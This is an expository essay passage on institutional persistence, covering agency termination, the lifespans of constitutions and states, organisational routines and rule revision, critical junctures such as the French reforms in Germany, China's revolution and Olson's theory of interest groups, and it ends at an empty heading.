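In January 2025 Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress, which, based on Lewis's results, put agencies founded by Democrats at greater risk. President Kennedy had set up the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 1961, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998. President Trump froze most foreign aid on his first day in office. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over the remaining programmes on 1 July, although Congress had passed no law abolishing the agency.

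USAID was more than sixty years old and had a statute behind it, but these were not enough to save it. Most of its programmes stopped, whereas a reorganisation usually moves them to another agency. Anyone studying how long agencies survive would have to decide whether USAID ended in 2025, when it lost its work, or will end only when Congress repeals that statute.

Statutes protected some other agencies better. On 14 March 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy", which required seven federal bodies to shrink to the minimum set by law. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the dismantling of three of them, including the Institute of Museum and Library Services. Also in March, Trump ordered the education secretary to prepare to close the Department of Education as far as the law allowed, though only Congress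 could abolish it. The department cut its staff by about half, and in July the Supreme Court let the cuts go ahead while a lawsuit continued.

Congress can also end an organisation by withholding money. In July 2025 it withdrew $1.1 billion it had already approved for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a nonprofit it had created in 1967. Within weeks the corporation announced that it would wind down.

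We would need a full count of the agencies that survived to measure how far the overall hazard rose, but these cases do show why an average hazard can mislead. Kaufman had already observed that the births and deaths of agencies come in spurts. For example, a hazard of 1% a year for nine years and 30% in the tenth averages 3.9%, close to Lewis's figure, but someone who watched only the first nine years would think the agencies were very safe.

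### Constitutions

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the typical lifespan of national constitutions adopted since 1789 at 19 years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, when by his calculation most of the adults who had accepted it would be dead.

In a summary of the research, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, the same authors estimate that about 7% of constitutions end before their second birthday. Half have ended by age 18, and 19% are left at age 50. The average hazard between any two ages is the logarithm of the ratio of the two survival shares, divided by the years between them:

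| Age | Share surviving at the end | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 93% | 3.6% |
| 2 to 18 | 50% | 3.9% |
| 18 to 50 | 19% | 3.0% |

Constitutions therefore end about as often as Lewis's agencies, and their risk of ending falls only slightly with age. This fall could happen even if no constitution becomes safer as it ages, because the fragile ones end first and leave the durable ones behind. Constitutions last about 12 years on average in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe. In a group made up equally of constitutions with these two average lifespans, each with a constant yearly risk, the group's yearly risk would fall from 5.1% in the first 18 years to 3.9% in the next 32. That is a fall of about a quarter, slightly more than the one in the table.

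Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, cover more matters in detail, and involve more groups in their drafting and later politics. The result on amendment complicates the argument about veto points, because a rule that makes amendments very difficult protects each clause from small changes but may leave a frustrated government no option except to replace the whole document. But stable countries may be better at writing flexible and inclusive constitutions, in which case the design would matter less than it seems.

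Countries also differ in what they count as a new constitution. The United States has amended its constitution 27 times and still counts it as one document. Dominican governments customarily issued a whole new constitution whenever they amended the old one, which helps explain why the country had so many in the nineteenth century. Some of those constitutions would have much longer lifespans if they were counted the American way.

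### Premodern states and the question of age

States generally outlast both their agencies and their constitutions. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman analysed 41 ancient empires and found an average lifespan of about 220 years. The lifespans fitted an exponential distribution, so an empire had about a 0.45% chance of falling in any given year, regardless of how long it had already lasted.

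Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*. Using a larger collection of several hundred premodern states, they found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states might become more fragile as they exhaust their environment, grow more complex or unequal, or let elites extract more from everyone else, but their data do not establish which of these causes produced the rise.

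The larger sample deserves more weight because Arbesman's data contain little information about old empires. If the hazard were constant and empires lasted 220 years on average, only about 17 of his 41 would reach the age of 200 and about seven would reach 400. He could easily have missed a moderate rise in the hazard with age.

But gaps in ancient records could also make the hazard appear to rise with a state's age when it doesn't. Historians are more likely to know of a state that lasted for centuries than of one that collapsed after a few decades. If 1,000 states faced a constant hazard of 1% a year, about 393 would end in the first fifty years. If half of those left no trace, a historian would see only 197 early endings among 803 known states and calculate a hazard of less than 0.6% a year for that period. If the records of longer-lived states were complete, the calculated hazard would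 then climb to 1% after year fifty, although the true hazard had stayed constant.

A mixture of strong and weak states would instead make the hazard appear to fall. The rise that Scheffer and colleagues found could therefore be too large or too small, depending on how many short-lived states are missing from the record and how much the recorded states differed in strength.

The available evidence suggests that age is a modest predictor of survival for agencies and constitutions, and that it did not protect premodern states. If we know nothing else about two agencies, the older one is more likely to survive. Age adds much less to the prediction once we know who founded an agency, whether a statute protects it and which party is in power. USAID's closure shows that an agency can survive for a long time and still be vulnerable to a danger that appears only occasionally.

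A state's rules can also outlast the state. China began choosing officials by written examination around 600, under the Sui dynasty. That dynasty fell within a few decades, but the examinations continued under later dynasties. Mongol rulers suspended them for a generation and then brought them back. The last dynasty abolished them in 1905, about 1,300 years after they began and a few years before it fell.

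## Routines and written procedures inside organisations

China's examinations could outlast a dynasty only because officials kept holding them. Rules inside an organisation also depend on the people who carry them out, and most of this work consists of routines, recognisable patterns of action that several people repeat. A written procedure may describe a routine, but staff can also follow routines that nobody has written down and ignore procedures that are still in the manual.

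### How a bureaucratic routine works

Suppose a benefits office requires claimants to report their income by the fifth of each month. On the sixth, a clerk lists the claimants who have not reported, stops their payments, sends each of them a standard letter and records the decision so that other staff can see what has happened. The steps always follow the same order, and new clerks learn them by working beside experienced ones. Nobody reconsiders each month whether stopping payments is a sensible way to prevent overpayments.

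Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, describe an organisation at work as a flow of messages. A message can be a manager's order, a date, a gauge reading or an application form in the post. Each person's response then becomes a message to someone else. In the benefits office, the payments section withholds the money when it receives the clerk's record. A person has to know the office to know what to do there on the sixth of the month.

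### Memory and truce

Nelson and Winter argue that routines last partly because they store what an organisation knows. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, so files and manuals hold only part of it, and organisations mostly "remember by doing". No member has to know more than their own job.

This makes a routine easy to continue and hard to redesign. A change that looks like an improvement to one employee can cause trouble for another, and no one knows enough about the whole routine to foresee it. Staff also lose skills that they don't use. If the benefits office stopped checking incomes by telephone ten years ago, the people who knew how to do it may have left.

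Losing staff can also change a routine. When the only person who knows part of a job leaves unexpectedly, the successor has to reconstruct that part and will probably do it somewhat differently. But colleagues do much of a newcomer's training, and they have their own reasons to discourage new ideas.

Those reasons are part of Nelson and Winter's second explanation, that a routine is a truce. Staff and managers have conflicting interests in workload, pay and status, and an established routine temporarily settles them. In their example, the official working day runs from 9:00 to 5:00, but little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Everyone expects this and plans around it. A manager who suddenly enforced the official hours would reopen the conflicts that the routine had settled.

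The terms of such a truce are mostly unwritten, so people may treat even a sensible proposal as the start of a dispute. Moving the benefits office's deadline from the fifth to the tenth would help claimants but give the payments section five fewer days to do its work. Even if the staff could cope, the head of that section might resist the change to show that others can't add to its workload.

The two explanations call for different remedies, because training can supply missing knowledge but will not persuade people to accept a worse bargain. Nelson and Winter support both explanations with reasoning and examples, and do not measure how long routines last. They had in mind mainly large organisations that provide the same goods or services for years, which describes a benefits office better than a research laboratory.

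### When following the rule becomes the aim

The sociologist Robert Merton described another source of rigidity in a 1940 essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A bureaucracy needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules closely and rewards them for doing so. Over time, they come to value compliance for its own sake and lose sight of what the rules were for. Merton called this the displacement of goals. It does most damage in unforeseen circumstances, because staff apply a rule even where it defeats its purpose.

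Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole in 1929. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled there on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. If the requirement was meant to show a lasting attachment to the country, the expedition was evidence in his favour, but officials counted it against him because the rule depended only on where he had been.

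In this case a rule defeated its likely purpose, but the case doesn't show what the officials valued. They may have thought the result absurd but lacked the legal power to avoid it, in which case giving them that power would have solved the problem. If they had come to see following the rules as their job, they might have refused Balchen even with that power.

### Selection for reliability

Merton saw rigidity as a harmful side effect of reliability. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that rigidity, which they called structural inertia, can also help an organisation survive. Customers, investors and politicians prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation must work in much the same way each day, and the routines that make this possible also make the organisation hard to change. If less reliable organisations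 close more often, the survivors will tend to be the rigid ones.

Suppose half of a group of offices are reliable but rigid, with a closure hazard of 2% a year, and the other half are flexible but erratic, with a hazard of 5%. After thirty years, the rigid offices make up 71% of those still open, although no office has become more rigid. This process would favour reliable offices even if they pursued a harmful aim, as long as the people who decided which offices to close cared more about reliability than about the aim.

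In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) summarise three reasons why researchers in this tradition expect attempts to adapt to fail. Reorganising is expensive and provokes resistance. Leaders know too little about their own organisation to design the right changes, and by the time they finish, conditions may have changed again. Most of the supporting evidence comes from private organisations, so Boin, Kofman and colleagues tested the idea on 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011. Of these agencies, 74 ended.

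One study of public agencies used changes in an agency's official mission statement as a sign of adaptation. Forty-two agencies never changed theirs, while 13 did so at least 20 times. Neither changing the statement nor leaving it alone had a statistically significant effect on an agency's survival. This gives little support to the claim that inertia protects public agencies, which seldom face competitors that could replace them.

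The timing of a change did seem to matter. Agencies that rewrote their mission the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about seven times the usual risk of termination, while those that rewrote it two years after such a law had only about an eighth. The researchers conclude that agencies do better to wait for instructions than to anticipate them. But these early changes occurred in only about 1% of the 4,885 agency-years, or roughly 50 cases. An agency in political trouble might also rewrite its mission to try to save itself, in which case the trouble would explain both the change and the closure.

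### The life histories of written rules

An organisation can keep the same mission for decades while rewriting the procedures that serve it. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied such changes in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), using Stanford University's archives from its foundation in 1891 until 1987. According to a 2003 review of the book, they coded rules on subjects including the student honour system, academic tenure, accounting and purchasing.

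Stanford created rules faster than it dropped them, Vakkuri (2002) reports in *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, a Finnish review of a book on the university's rules. But the number of rules did not grow exponentially, and the university's growth did not directly explain the increase. New administrative rules tended to follow problems such as falling public funding or tighter outside regulation. Later revisions were mostly small, because the first version of a rule had fixed its basic structure.

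The more often Stanford had revised a rule, the more likely it was to revise that rule again. It created and revised fewer rules within an established rule system than when the whole system changed, such as when a manual began a new period for its administrative rules in 1961. This is because people who write rules tend to think the ones from their own period are sensible.

The finding about repeated revision has two possible explanations. Each revision may create new problems that need correcting, or some rules may deal with subjects that keep changing, such as tuition fees. Suppose half of all rules average 0.05 revisions a year and the other half 0.2, and that a revision has no effect on later ones. After ten years, the rules that nobody has revised will average about 0.08 revisions a year from then on, and those with three or more revisions will average about 0.19. Past revisions would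 therefore predict future ones without causing them.

Other organisations also revise their rules often. Nikolaus Beck and Alfred Kieser counted some 655 changes to 246 personnel rules at a German bank over eighteen years (cited in Osadchiy, 2011, *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*). If all the rules had existed throughout, each would have changed about once every seven years on average. The true rate was probably higher, because any rules introduced later had less time to change. *Dynamic Rulemaking* counts 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three US agencies. The agencies made many of these revisions without any formal duty to review the rule, partly because affected groups pressed for changes.

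A rule can be revised often and still keep the same aim, as with the French family-benefits fund's scoring models. Small revisions may even help a rule survive by removing the faults that cause most complaints.

How fast an organisation revises its rules also depends on who has to agree. Osadchiy's study of UNESCO's World Heritage programme from 1977 to 2004 found that rule changes took longer when the people making them were more culturally diverse. Veto player theory would predict this if cultural differences made the rule-makers' preferences diverge.

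### Variation in everyday performance

A routine can also change while its written procedure stays the same. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, object to the traditional view that routines produce inertia. They distinguish the general idea of a routine (its "ostensive" aspect) from the specific actions of particular people at a particular time (its "performative" aspect). People use the general idea to guide what they do, but they have to adapt it to each case, and their actions shape what everyone understands the routine to be.

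Feldman had studied routines such as hiring and training, and found that most changed substantially while she watched. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues describe three kinds of effort that she saw behind these changes. People repair a routine that has produced a bad result, expand it when it opens up new possibilities, and strive to improve it when the result falls short of their ideals. In the benefits office, clerks might start telephoning claimants because too many letters come back undelivered. If the calls reveal that some claimants qualify for other benefits, the clerks might begin to offer those too, which the routine's designers had not planned.

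Nelson and Winter also expected staff to break rules and cut corners, so the two sides agree that performances vary but differ over how much the variations add up. Suppose an interview with a claimant normally takes 60 minutes, and each one randomly runs a minute longer or shorter than staff intend. If staff aim for 60 minutes every time, the hundredth interview will take 59 or 61 minutes. If they instead aim for the length of the previous interview, the deviations accumulate. After *n* interviews, the length will typically differ from the original by √*n* minutes, which is 10 minutes after a hundred interviews.

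Supervision, training and written standards can all bring people back towards the original routine, so whether it changes depends partly on how strongly the organisation enforces it. The evidence for change comes largely from close observation of a few workplaces. It shows convincingly that routines can change from within, but not how often they do, or whether staff who change a routine's steps also change its aim.

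### What discretion does to a bad rule

Managers can rarely watch front-line staff closely enough to control everything they do, so staff can soften a rule that harms people. A benefits clerk might accept a form on the eighth, after the deadline, and record it as arriving on the fifth. The claimant gets paid, and judging by the office's records, the deadline seems to cause few problems.

Feldman, Pentland and their co-authors describe two cases in which people worked around rules. Lucy Suchman studied an office procedure for filing documents in triplicate. Its seven steps were clearly defined but complicated to follow in practice, and staff had to use their judgement to make it look in the end as if they had followed the sequence. In Denmark, the directors of a research laboratory worked around their university's hiring rules to get the people they needed. Their efforts to satisfy both the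 university and the laboratory eventually changed how they thought about the laboratory's work. Suchman's case shows how a record can conceal a workaround, though neither case shows that a workaround helped a bad rule persist.

Some invented numbers show when this concealment would matter. Suppose strict enforcement of the deadline wrongly stops 1,000 payments a month, one in twenty affected claimants complains, and managers review any rule that attracts more than 20 complaints a month. The 50 monthly complaints lead to a review, and managers repeal the rule after six months, by which time it has wrongly stopped 6,000 payments.

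Now suppose clerks quietly keep payments going for nine out of ten of these claimants. The rule then wrongly stops only 100 payments a month and attracts five complaints, so nobody reviews it. After five years it has done as much harm as the strict rule did in six months, and after ten years twice as much. The remaining harm may also fall mainly on people who don't know they can ask a clerk for help.

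This result depends on managers acting on complaints. If they would have ignored all 50 complaints, discretion prevents 90% of the harm without delaying any change to the deadline. Clerks can also use their discretion openly, by recording each exception they make. A record of 900 exceptions a month would be stronger evidence against the deadline than 50 complaints, but a clerk who keeps one is admitting to breaking the rule. Clerks are more likely to keep a record if their managers promise not to punish them for the exceptions.

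Strict compliance can also expose a bad rule. Nelson and Winter note that a sudden return to official standards can disrupt an organisation that has adapted to people ignoring them. Suppose clerks usually overlook missed deadlines, and managers receive five complaints a month. If the clerks enforced the deadline exactly for one month, the managers would receive 50. Software that enforced it automatically would have the same effect every month until somebody changed the rule.

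## Critical junctures: war, revolution and conquest

Staff and managers can keep a bad rule going for decades, but a war or revolution may remove them. US agencies, for example, closed more often in wartime. Many social scientists think institutions change mainly during such upheavals, which they call critical junctures. The idea is easy to misuse, because almost any lasting institution began in a period that looks turbulent in hindsight.

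Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices become much more likely to affect a particular outcome. The period has to be short compared with the process it sets off, so a decade of turmoil can be a critical juncture for an outcome that historians observe a century later, but not for one they observe the following year.

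A period can also be critical for one institution but not another. France has kept Napoleon's civil code, but it went through about a dozen constitutions between 1791 and 1875. The revolutionary years therefore settled much of French private law but not how France would be governed.

Slow causes do not fit the definition of a critical juncture, even if their effect is sudden. In the example of the two clans that shared a port, the prize for breaking the truce grew for twenty years before one of them attacked. Capoccia and Kelemen would call the attack a tipping point, because the danger had risen steadily and there was no brief period when anyone had unusual freedom to choose.

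They also reject the idea that small accidents usually decide the result. W. Brian Arthur imagined an island with no traffic rule, where drivers gradually settle on one side of the road by chance. In Europe, governments often made the choice. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and several other countries. Anyone studying a critical juncture therefore needs to know who had the power to decide.

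Researchers still disagree about how free those people are. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, report that some scholars treat free choice as part of the definition, while many others think conditions before the crisis strongly shape its result. This disagreement affects what people can learn from a crisis, because if an earlier balance of power had already decided the outcome, the crisis affected when the change came but not what it was.

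### Loosened constraints and a ready replacement

A crisis may weaken an institution's defenders without supplying a replacement for the institution. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, separates permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which shape what they do with that freedom. For example, a lost war that discredits a government is a permissive condition, and a party with a draft constitution and enough support to adopt it is a productive one. The old rules may return after the crisis if no such party exists, and a government that has not been discredited by a war can probably block the draft.

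This distinction has a simple consequence for how long an institution lasts. If a crisis loosens the constraints with probability *c* each year, and a replacement is ready in a fraction *p* of crises, the yearly hazard from this source is

*h* = *c* × *p*

With a crisis every twenty years on average and a replacement ready one time in five, the annual hazard is 5% × 0.2 = 1%, which gives a half-life of 69 years. If reformers prepared well enough to have a replacement ready three times in five, the half-life would fall to 23 years, even if crises became no more frequent. The calculation assumes that a ready replacement always wins, so it gives an upper limit on what preparation can achieve.

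### Why near misses count

Historians often find critical junctures by tracing an existing institution back to its origins, so every crisis they find this way ended in change. Capoccia and Kelemen object that people can also come close to replacing an institution and then restore it. Leaving out these near misses makes crises look more decisive than they are and can mislead researchers about which crises bring change.

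The invented figures below cover 40 crises, of which 24 involved a foreign occupation.

| | Institution changed | Old institution restored |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign occupation | 6 | 18 |
| No occupation | 4 | 12 |

Only a quarter of the crises on the full list led to change, and the share was the same with or without an occupation. A historian who studied only the ten changes would see only crises that led to change, most of which involved an occupation.

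In 1932, armed supporters of Finland's far-right Lapua Movement gathered at Mäntsälä, north of Helsinki, and demanded that the government resign. President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, whom the movement had helped to elect, told them in a radio address to go home. Most of them did, and the authorities then banned the movement. A study of only the European democracies that collapsed between the wars would omit this near miss, which is valuable evidence about what the president's decision could prevent. Capoccia included such cases in his work on interwar Europe, comparing democracies that broke down with others that survived a serious threat.

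To count near misses, a researcher has to judge what else could have happened. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend considering only available options that the people involved discussed and narrowly rejected. Archives may contain as much about these options as about the ones chosen. The researcher should also avoid predicting consequences too far ahead, since other things would have changed.

Comparing similar countries can help, because one government may have made a choice that its neighbour rejected. But such cases are not fully independent. Finnish politicians in 1932 knew what had happened in Italy ten years earlier, which may have made them less willing to compromise with an armed movement.

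Capoccia and Kelemen also propose a score for how critical a juncture was:

*CJ* = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁/*T*₀)

Here *P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is how long the juncture lasted, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm stops events from getting high scores merely because they are very old.

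Three imaginary crises, each lasting one year and followed by the outcome fifty years later, show how the score works:

| Crisis | Lowest probability | Probability afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an unlikely outcome fairly likely | 10% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Makes a likely outcome slightly more likely | 90% | 95% | 0.2 |
| Nearly destroys a democracy, which then recovers | 30% | 90% | 2.1 |

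The democracy in the last row might also have had a 90% chance of surviving before the crisis. Comparing its chances before and after would then show no effect, but measuring from the lowest point shows how much depended on decisions made during the crisis. Nobody knows these probabilities for real crises. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to clarify what people disagree about when they argue over which crisis mattered more, and don't suggest that historians calculate scores.

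### French reforms in Germany

The wars that followed the French Revolution come unusually close to an experiment in replacing institutions by force. French armies firmly controlled the Rhineland by 1795, and from 1806 Napoleon set up satellite states in north-western Germany. In these areas the French abolished the guilds, which had restricted entry to most urban trades, and the nobility's feudal privileges. They also introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. Most of southern and eastern Germany never came under French rule.

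It was disputed whether such reforms would help or harm an economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that good institutions have to evolve and cannot be designed, which implies that a legal code imposed by a foreign army should do badly. But if guilds and nobles were holding back the economy, removing them by force might let it grow.

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, tested this on 19 German territories, counting how many years each had spent under French rule between 1792 and 1815. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns with more than 5,000 inhabitants, because reliable income figures do not exist for the period. They left out states too small for this share to mean much.

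They compared how much the urban share of each territory's population changed, not just its level after the occupation, because western Germany might have been more urban anyway. In an invented example, the share of people living in towns rises from 10% in 1800 to 40% in 1900 in the occupied areas, and from 9% to 30% in the others. The occupied areas gain 30 percentage points and the others 21. If both would have gained the same number of points without the French, the occupation accounts for the extra 9.

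Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the French occupation did lasting economic harm. In many of their estimates, towns grew significantly faster in the occupied areas. They report that this happened mainly after 1850, a generation or more after the French had left. They suggest that the reforms broke the power of groups opposed to economic change, and that this helped towns grow once industrial technology arrived. The difference also appeared late in India, where the landlord districts fell behind only when new seeds and fertilisers became available.

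To check whether the reforms themselves explained the growth, the researchers recorded when each territory adopted a civil code, ended serfdom, let peasants buy out their feudal obligations and abolished its guilds. They used the years of French rule as an instrument for these reforms. This was meant to separate reforms the French had imposed from those a government chose for its own reasons. Baden, for example, adopted a version of the French code in 1810 without being occupied. The results again suggested that reform had sizeable benefits.

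The occupied areas might have grown faster even without the reforms. The researchers argue that France conquered them to protect itself and spread its ideals, and that hardly anyone in 1800 could have known where industry would develop. But the areas could still have had advantages that played no part in France's decision to conquer them. Much of Germany's coal lay in the Ruhr and the Saar, which both came under French rule, and the Rhine was already a major trade route. The researchers accept that the occupied areas may have had greater industrial potential regardless of the reforms.

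Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley (2016) make a stronger objection in *The French Revolution and German Industrialization*. They dispute both the data and the causal account, arguing that German reform was a long process that a list of dates misrepresents, and that French rule does not explain where industry grew. Saxony fits the original theory poorly because it was one of the first German regions to industrialise, although it never came under direct French rule and did not introduce its civil code until 1863.

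There are also only 19 territories, and the occupied ones are mostly neighbours in the west and north-west. Restricting the comparison to Germany west of the Elbe gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the backwardness of the east explains them, but neighbouring territories are still not independent cases. There is fairly good evidence that the imposed reforms did not ruin these economies, but much weaker evidence on how much of the growth they caused.

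After Napoleon's defeat, the French reforms lasted longer in some parts of Germany than in others. The Congress of Vienna gave most of the Rhineland to Prussia in 1815. Local elites who had risen under the French fought successfully to keep the civil and commercial codes, and Prussia was inclined to continue reform anyway. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and reversed most of the reforms, partly because they relied on the old institutions to justify their claim to rule.

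These territories had all experienced French reform, so the occupation alone cannot explain why some kept the new rules. But the Rhineland differed from the others in how long the French had ruled it, as well as in who ruled it next. It spent almost two decades under the French, whereas the Kingdom of Westphalia, which included Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, lasted only from 1807 to 1813. Six years may have been too short for many people to build businesses or buy land under the new laws and so gain a reason to defend them.

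### The return of China's old elite

The Communist government that took power in China in 1949 went much further than the French. It took land from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer families, and a great many landlords died in the campaign. In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, universities suspended their normal entrance examinations for more than a decade. Officials also held a family's former class against its children when they applied for education or jobs.

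*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) uses historical records and modern surveys to test whether this had a lasting effect on who was well off. It finds that economic differences between families shrank in the short run. But people whose grandparents belonged to the pre-revolutionary elite now earn 16% more than others and have over 11% more years of education.

The grandchildren of the old elite could not have inherited much land or money, so the researchers looked for something that the state had failed to confiscate. Compared with other people, these grandchildren were more individualistic, more favourable to markets and education, and more likely to think that success depends on hard work. The researchers infer that families had passed on values and skills, and in later work they add that kinship networks also survived.

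This explanation fits the timing. Knowing how to run a business was of little use on a collective farm and could be dangerous during the Cultural Revolution. After the government began allowing private enterprise in the late 1970s, the same knowledge could raise a family's income. Someone who measured incomes in 1975 might reasonably have thought that the old elite's advantage was permanently gone.

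The survey cannot show how large the gap would have been without the revolution, so the 16% difference might be a small remnant of a much larger one. The study also misses families that fled or did not survive, and officials made mistakes when assigning class labels, which would probably make the measured gap too small. The relationship between values and income is only a correlation, and earning more may itself make people more favourable to markets.

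Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures families' social position, not the rules that once supported it. China's farmland still belongs to rural collectives rather than private landlords. The revolution therefore ended landlordism as an institution but only interrupted the advantage of the families who had benefited from it.

### Olson's claim about interest groups

Mancur Olson made a more general argument about war and conquest in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He thought West Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after the Second World War because defeat and occupation had destroyed the interest groups that slow an economy down.

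The argument begins with the fact that a group can gain more from a favour than it pays, because the rest of the country bears most of the cost. Suppose the members of a trade association earn 1% of national income, and the association can obtain a tariff that brings them 10 million but costs the whole country 500 million. The members would bear only about 5 million of that cost, so the tariff is worthwhile for them. By this reasoning, the association would support any favour that cost the country less than 100 times what its members gained.

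Olson thought such groups form slowly because each potential member would prefer others to do the organising. Once they exist, they seldom disband, so a country that stays peaceful and stable for a long time accumulates them. Their tariffs, licences and work rules make it harder to adopt new technology. A dictatorship or a foreign occupation can remove many of these groups at once.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person between 1950 and 1973 grew by about 8% a year in Japan and 5% in Germany, compared with about 2.5% in Britain. These figures fit Olson's theory, but they also fit the simpler theory that a country that has lost factories and railways but still has its engineers can grow quickly by rebuilding, even if every interest group survives. If war reduces output to 60% of its normal level, and that normal level rises by 2% a year, catching up within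 fifteen years requires growth of about 5.5% a year.

Growth in countries that did not lose the war further complicates Olson's explanation. Spain, for example, stayed neutral and grew by more than 5% a year over the same period. A supporter of Olson could reply that Spain's civil war and dictatorship may also have weakened its interest groups. That is a fair point, but accepting it leaves few fast-growing European countries that could count against the theory.

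Researchers have therefore looked for tests that do not depend on the post-war boom. Olson compared the American states, counting the years since each had joined the Union or, for the former Confederacy, since its defeat in 1865. Incomes grew faster between 1965 and 1978 in states with fewer such years. However, the South was also poor enough to have room to catch up, and people were moving there for other reasons.

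Kwang Choi tested Olson's theory with an index of how long interest groups had been able to accumulate in 18 rich countries, and found slower growth where they had had more time. In *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States* (1988), Virginia Gray and David Lowery used more direct measures of interest groups in the American states and found little support for the theory. Jac Heckelman reviewed some 25 years of tests in *Explaining the Rain* (2007) and judged the evidence favourable on balance, though the results varied with how researchers measured interest groups and stability.

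Most of these tests assume that upheaval removes interest groups and check only whether growth follows. In West Germany the groups soon returned in a different form. By the end of 1949, sixteen large industrial unions had formed a new federation, and employers and farmers had national associations again. Olson believed that very broad organisations do less damage than narrow ones, because their members bear more of the cost of any favour the organisation obtains. On this view, the occupation may have mattered more for influencing which kind of group replaced the old ones than for removing them.

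### Junctures that settle nothing

Michael Bernhard (2015), in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, argues that a critical juncture may produce a regime that fails to take hold and soon gives way to another crisis, which loosens the constraints again before anyone has had time to rebuild them. Accounts of critical junctures usually end instead with a new arrangement that lasts.

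Germany's history shows that defeat in war does not reliably lead to lasting reform. The monarchy fell in 1918 as Germany lost the First World War, and a republic followed. In 1933 the republic gave way to a dictatorship, which left its fourteen-year-old constitution effectively dead. The dictatorship ended in military defeat in 1945, and two new German states began in 1949. A historian who started from West Germany's stable democracy and traced it back to the occupation might overlook the earlier defeat and conclude that losing a war leads to lasting reform.

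The last juncture in such a series can be misleading. Suppose each new regime has a one-in-four chance of lasting, and those that fail collapse after five years on average. A country will then go through an average of three failures and about fifteen years of turmoil before it reaches a regime that lasts. The final crisis may have been no different from the earlier ones, and its outcome could have been luck, although historians will probably find something distinctive about that crisis.

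Institutions can survive the fall of the regime that created them. Bismarck's government introduced compulsory health insurance for many German workers in 1883. The scheme continued under four regimes within a lifetime: the empire, the republic, the Nazi dictatorship and West Germany. The Nazis took control of its administration away from elected representatives, and later governments changed many of its rules, but sickness funds kept collecting contributions and paying for treatment. A study of constitutions would therefore find far less stability in this period than a study of health insurance.

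### When crises lead countries to the same result

Traversa (2026), in *Power and Convergent Institutional Change*, describes "focal junctures", crises that reduce people's options and in which a shift of power pushes many governments towards similar rules at about the same time. Researchers usually expect countries to diverge after a critical juncture, since loosened constraints give people more options.

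His main example is Latin America after the debt crisis of the 1980s. Governments there had borrowed heavily at variable interest rates, which rose sharply after the United States turned to fighting inflation in 1979. Mexico suspended its debt payments in 1982, and private lending to the whole region collapsed. This let banks, foreign governments and international lenders tie new credit to a timetable of reforms that included lower trade barriers and the sale of state-owned companies.

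Traversa follows 17 countries with an index that averages scores for trade, finance, taxation, privatisation and labour rules, from 0 for extensive state control to 1 for full liberalisation. The regional average rose from about 0.55 in 1982 to more than 0.80 in 1994, and the differences between countries shrank, especially after 1989. Because the countries started with different levels of debt and different political systems, Traversa thinks outside pressure explains the similarity better than domestic politics does.

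Some of this convergence could result from the scale, because a country at 0.7 has less room to rise than one at 0.4. If both close 60% of their distance to the maximum of 1, they reach 0.88 and 0.76, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12 even if nobody pressed them to converge. Market-oriented ideas were also spreading among economists and politicians at the time. To separate the influence of these ideas from that of the creditors, a researcher would need to compare these countries with similar ones that had no debts to renegotiate.

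Governments can also converge without a creditor to enforce the terms. In Traversa's second example, countries faced similar pressures once capital could move freely across borders, because high taxes might drive investment elsewhere. Many responded by adopting value-added taxes and changing how they taxed companies. A new government in one country could do little to change these pressures.

This difference might affect how long the reforms last. Argentina repaid its debt to the International Monetary Fund early, in 2006, which removed one source of outside pressure. It moved private pension funds back into the state system in 2008 and renationalised most of the oil company YPF in 2012. The pensions takeover came during a new financial crisis, so freedom from the Fund was at most part of the reason. Argentina kept its value-added tax, which provides a reliable income to whichever government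 is in power.

### What makes the new rules last

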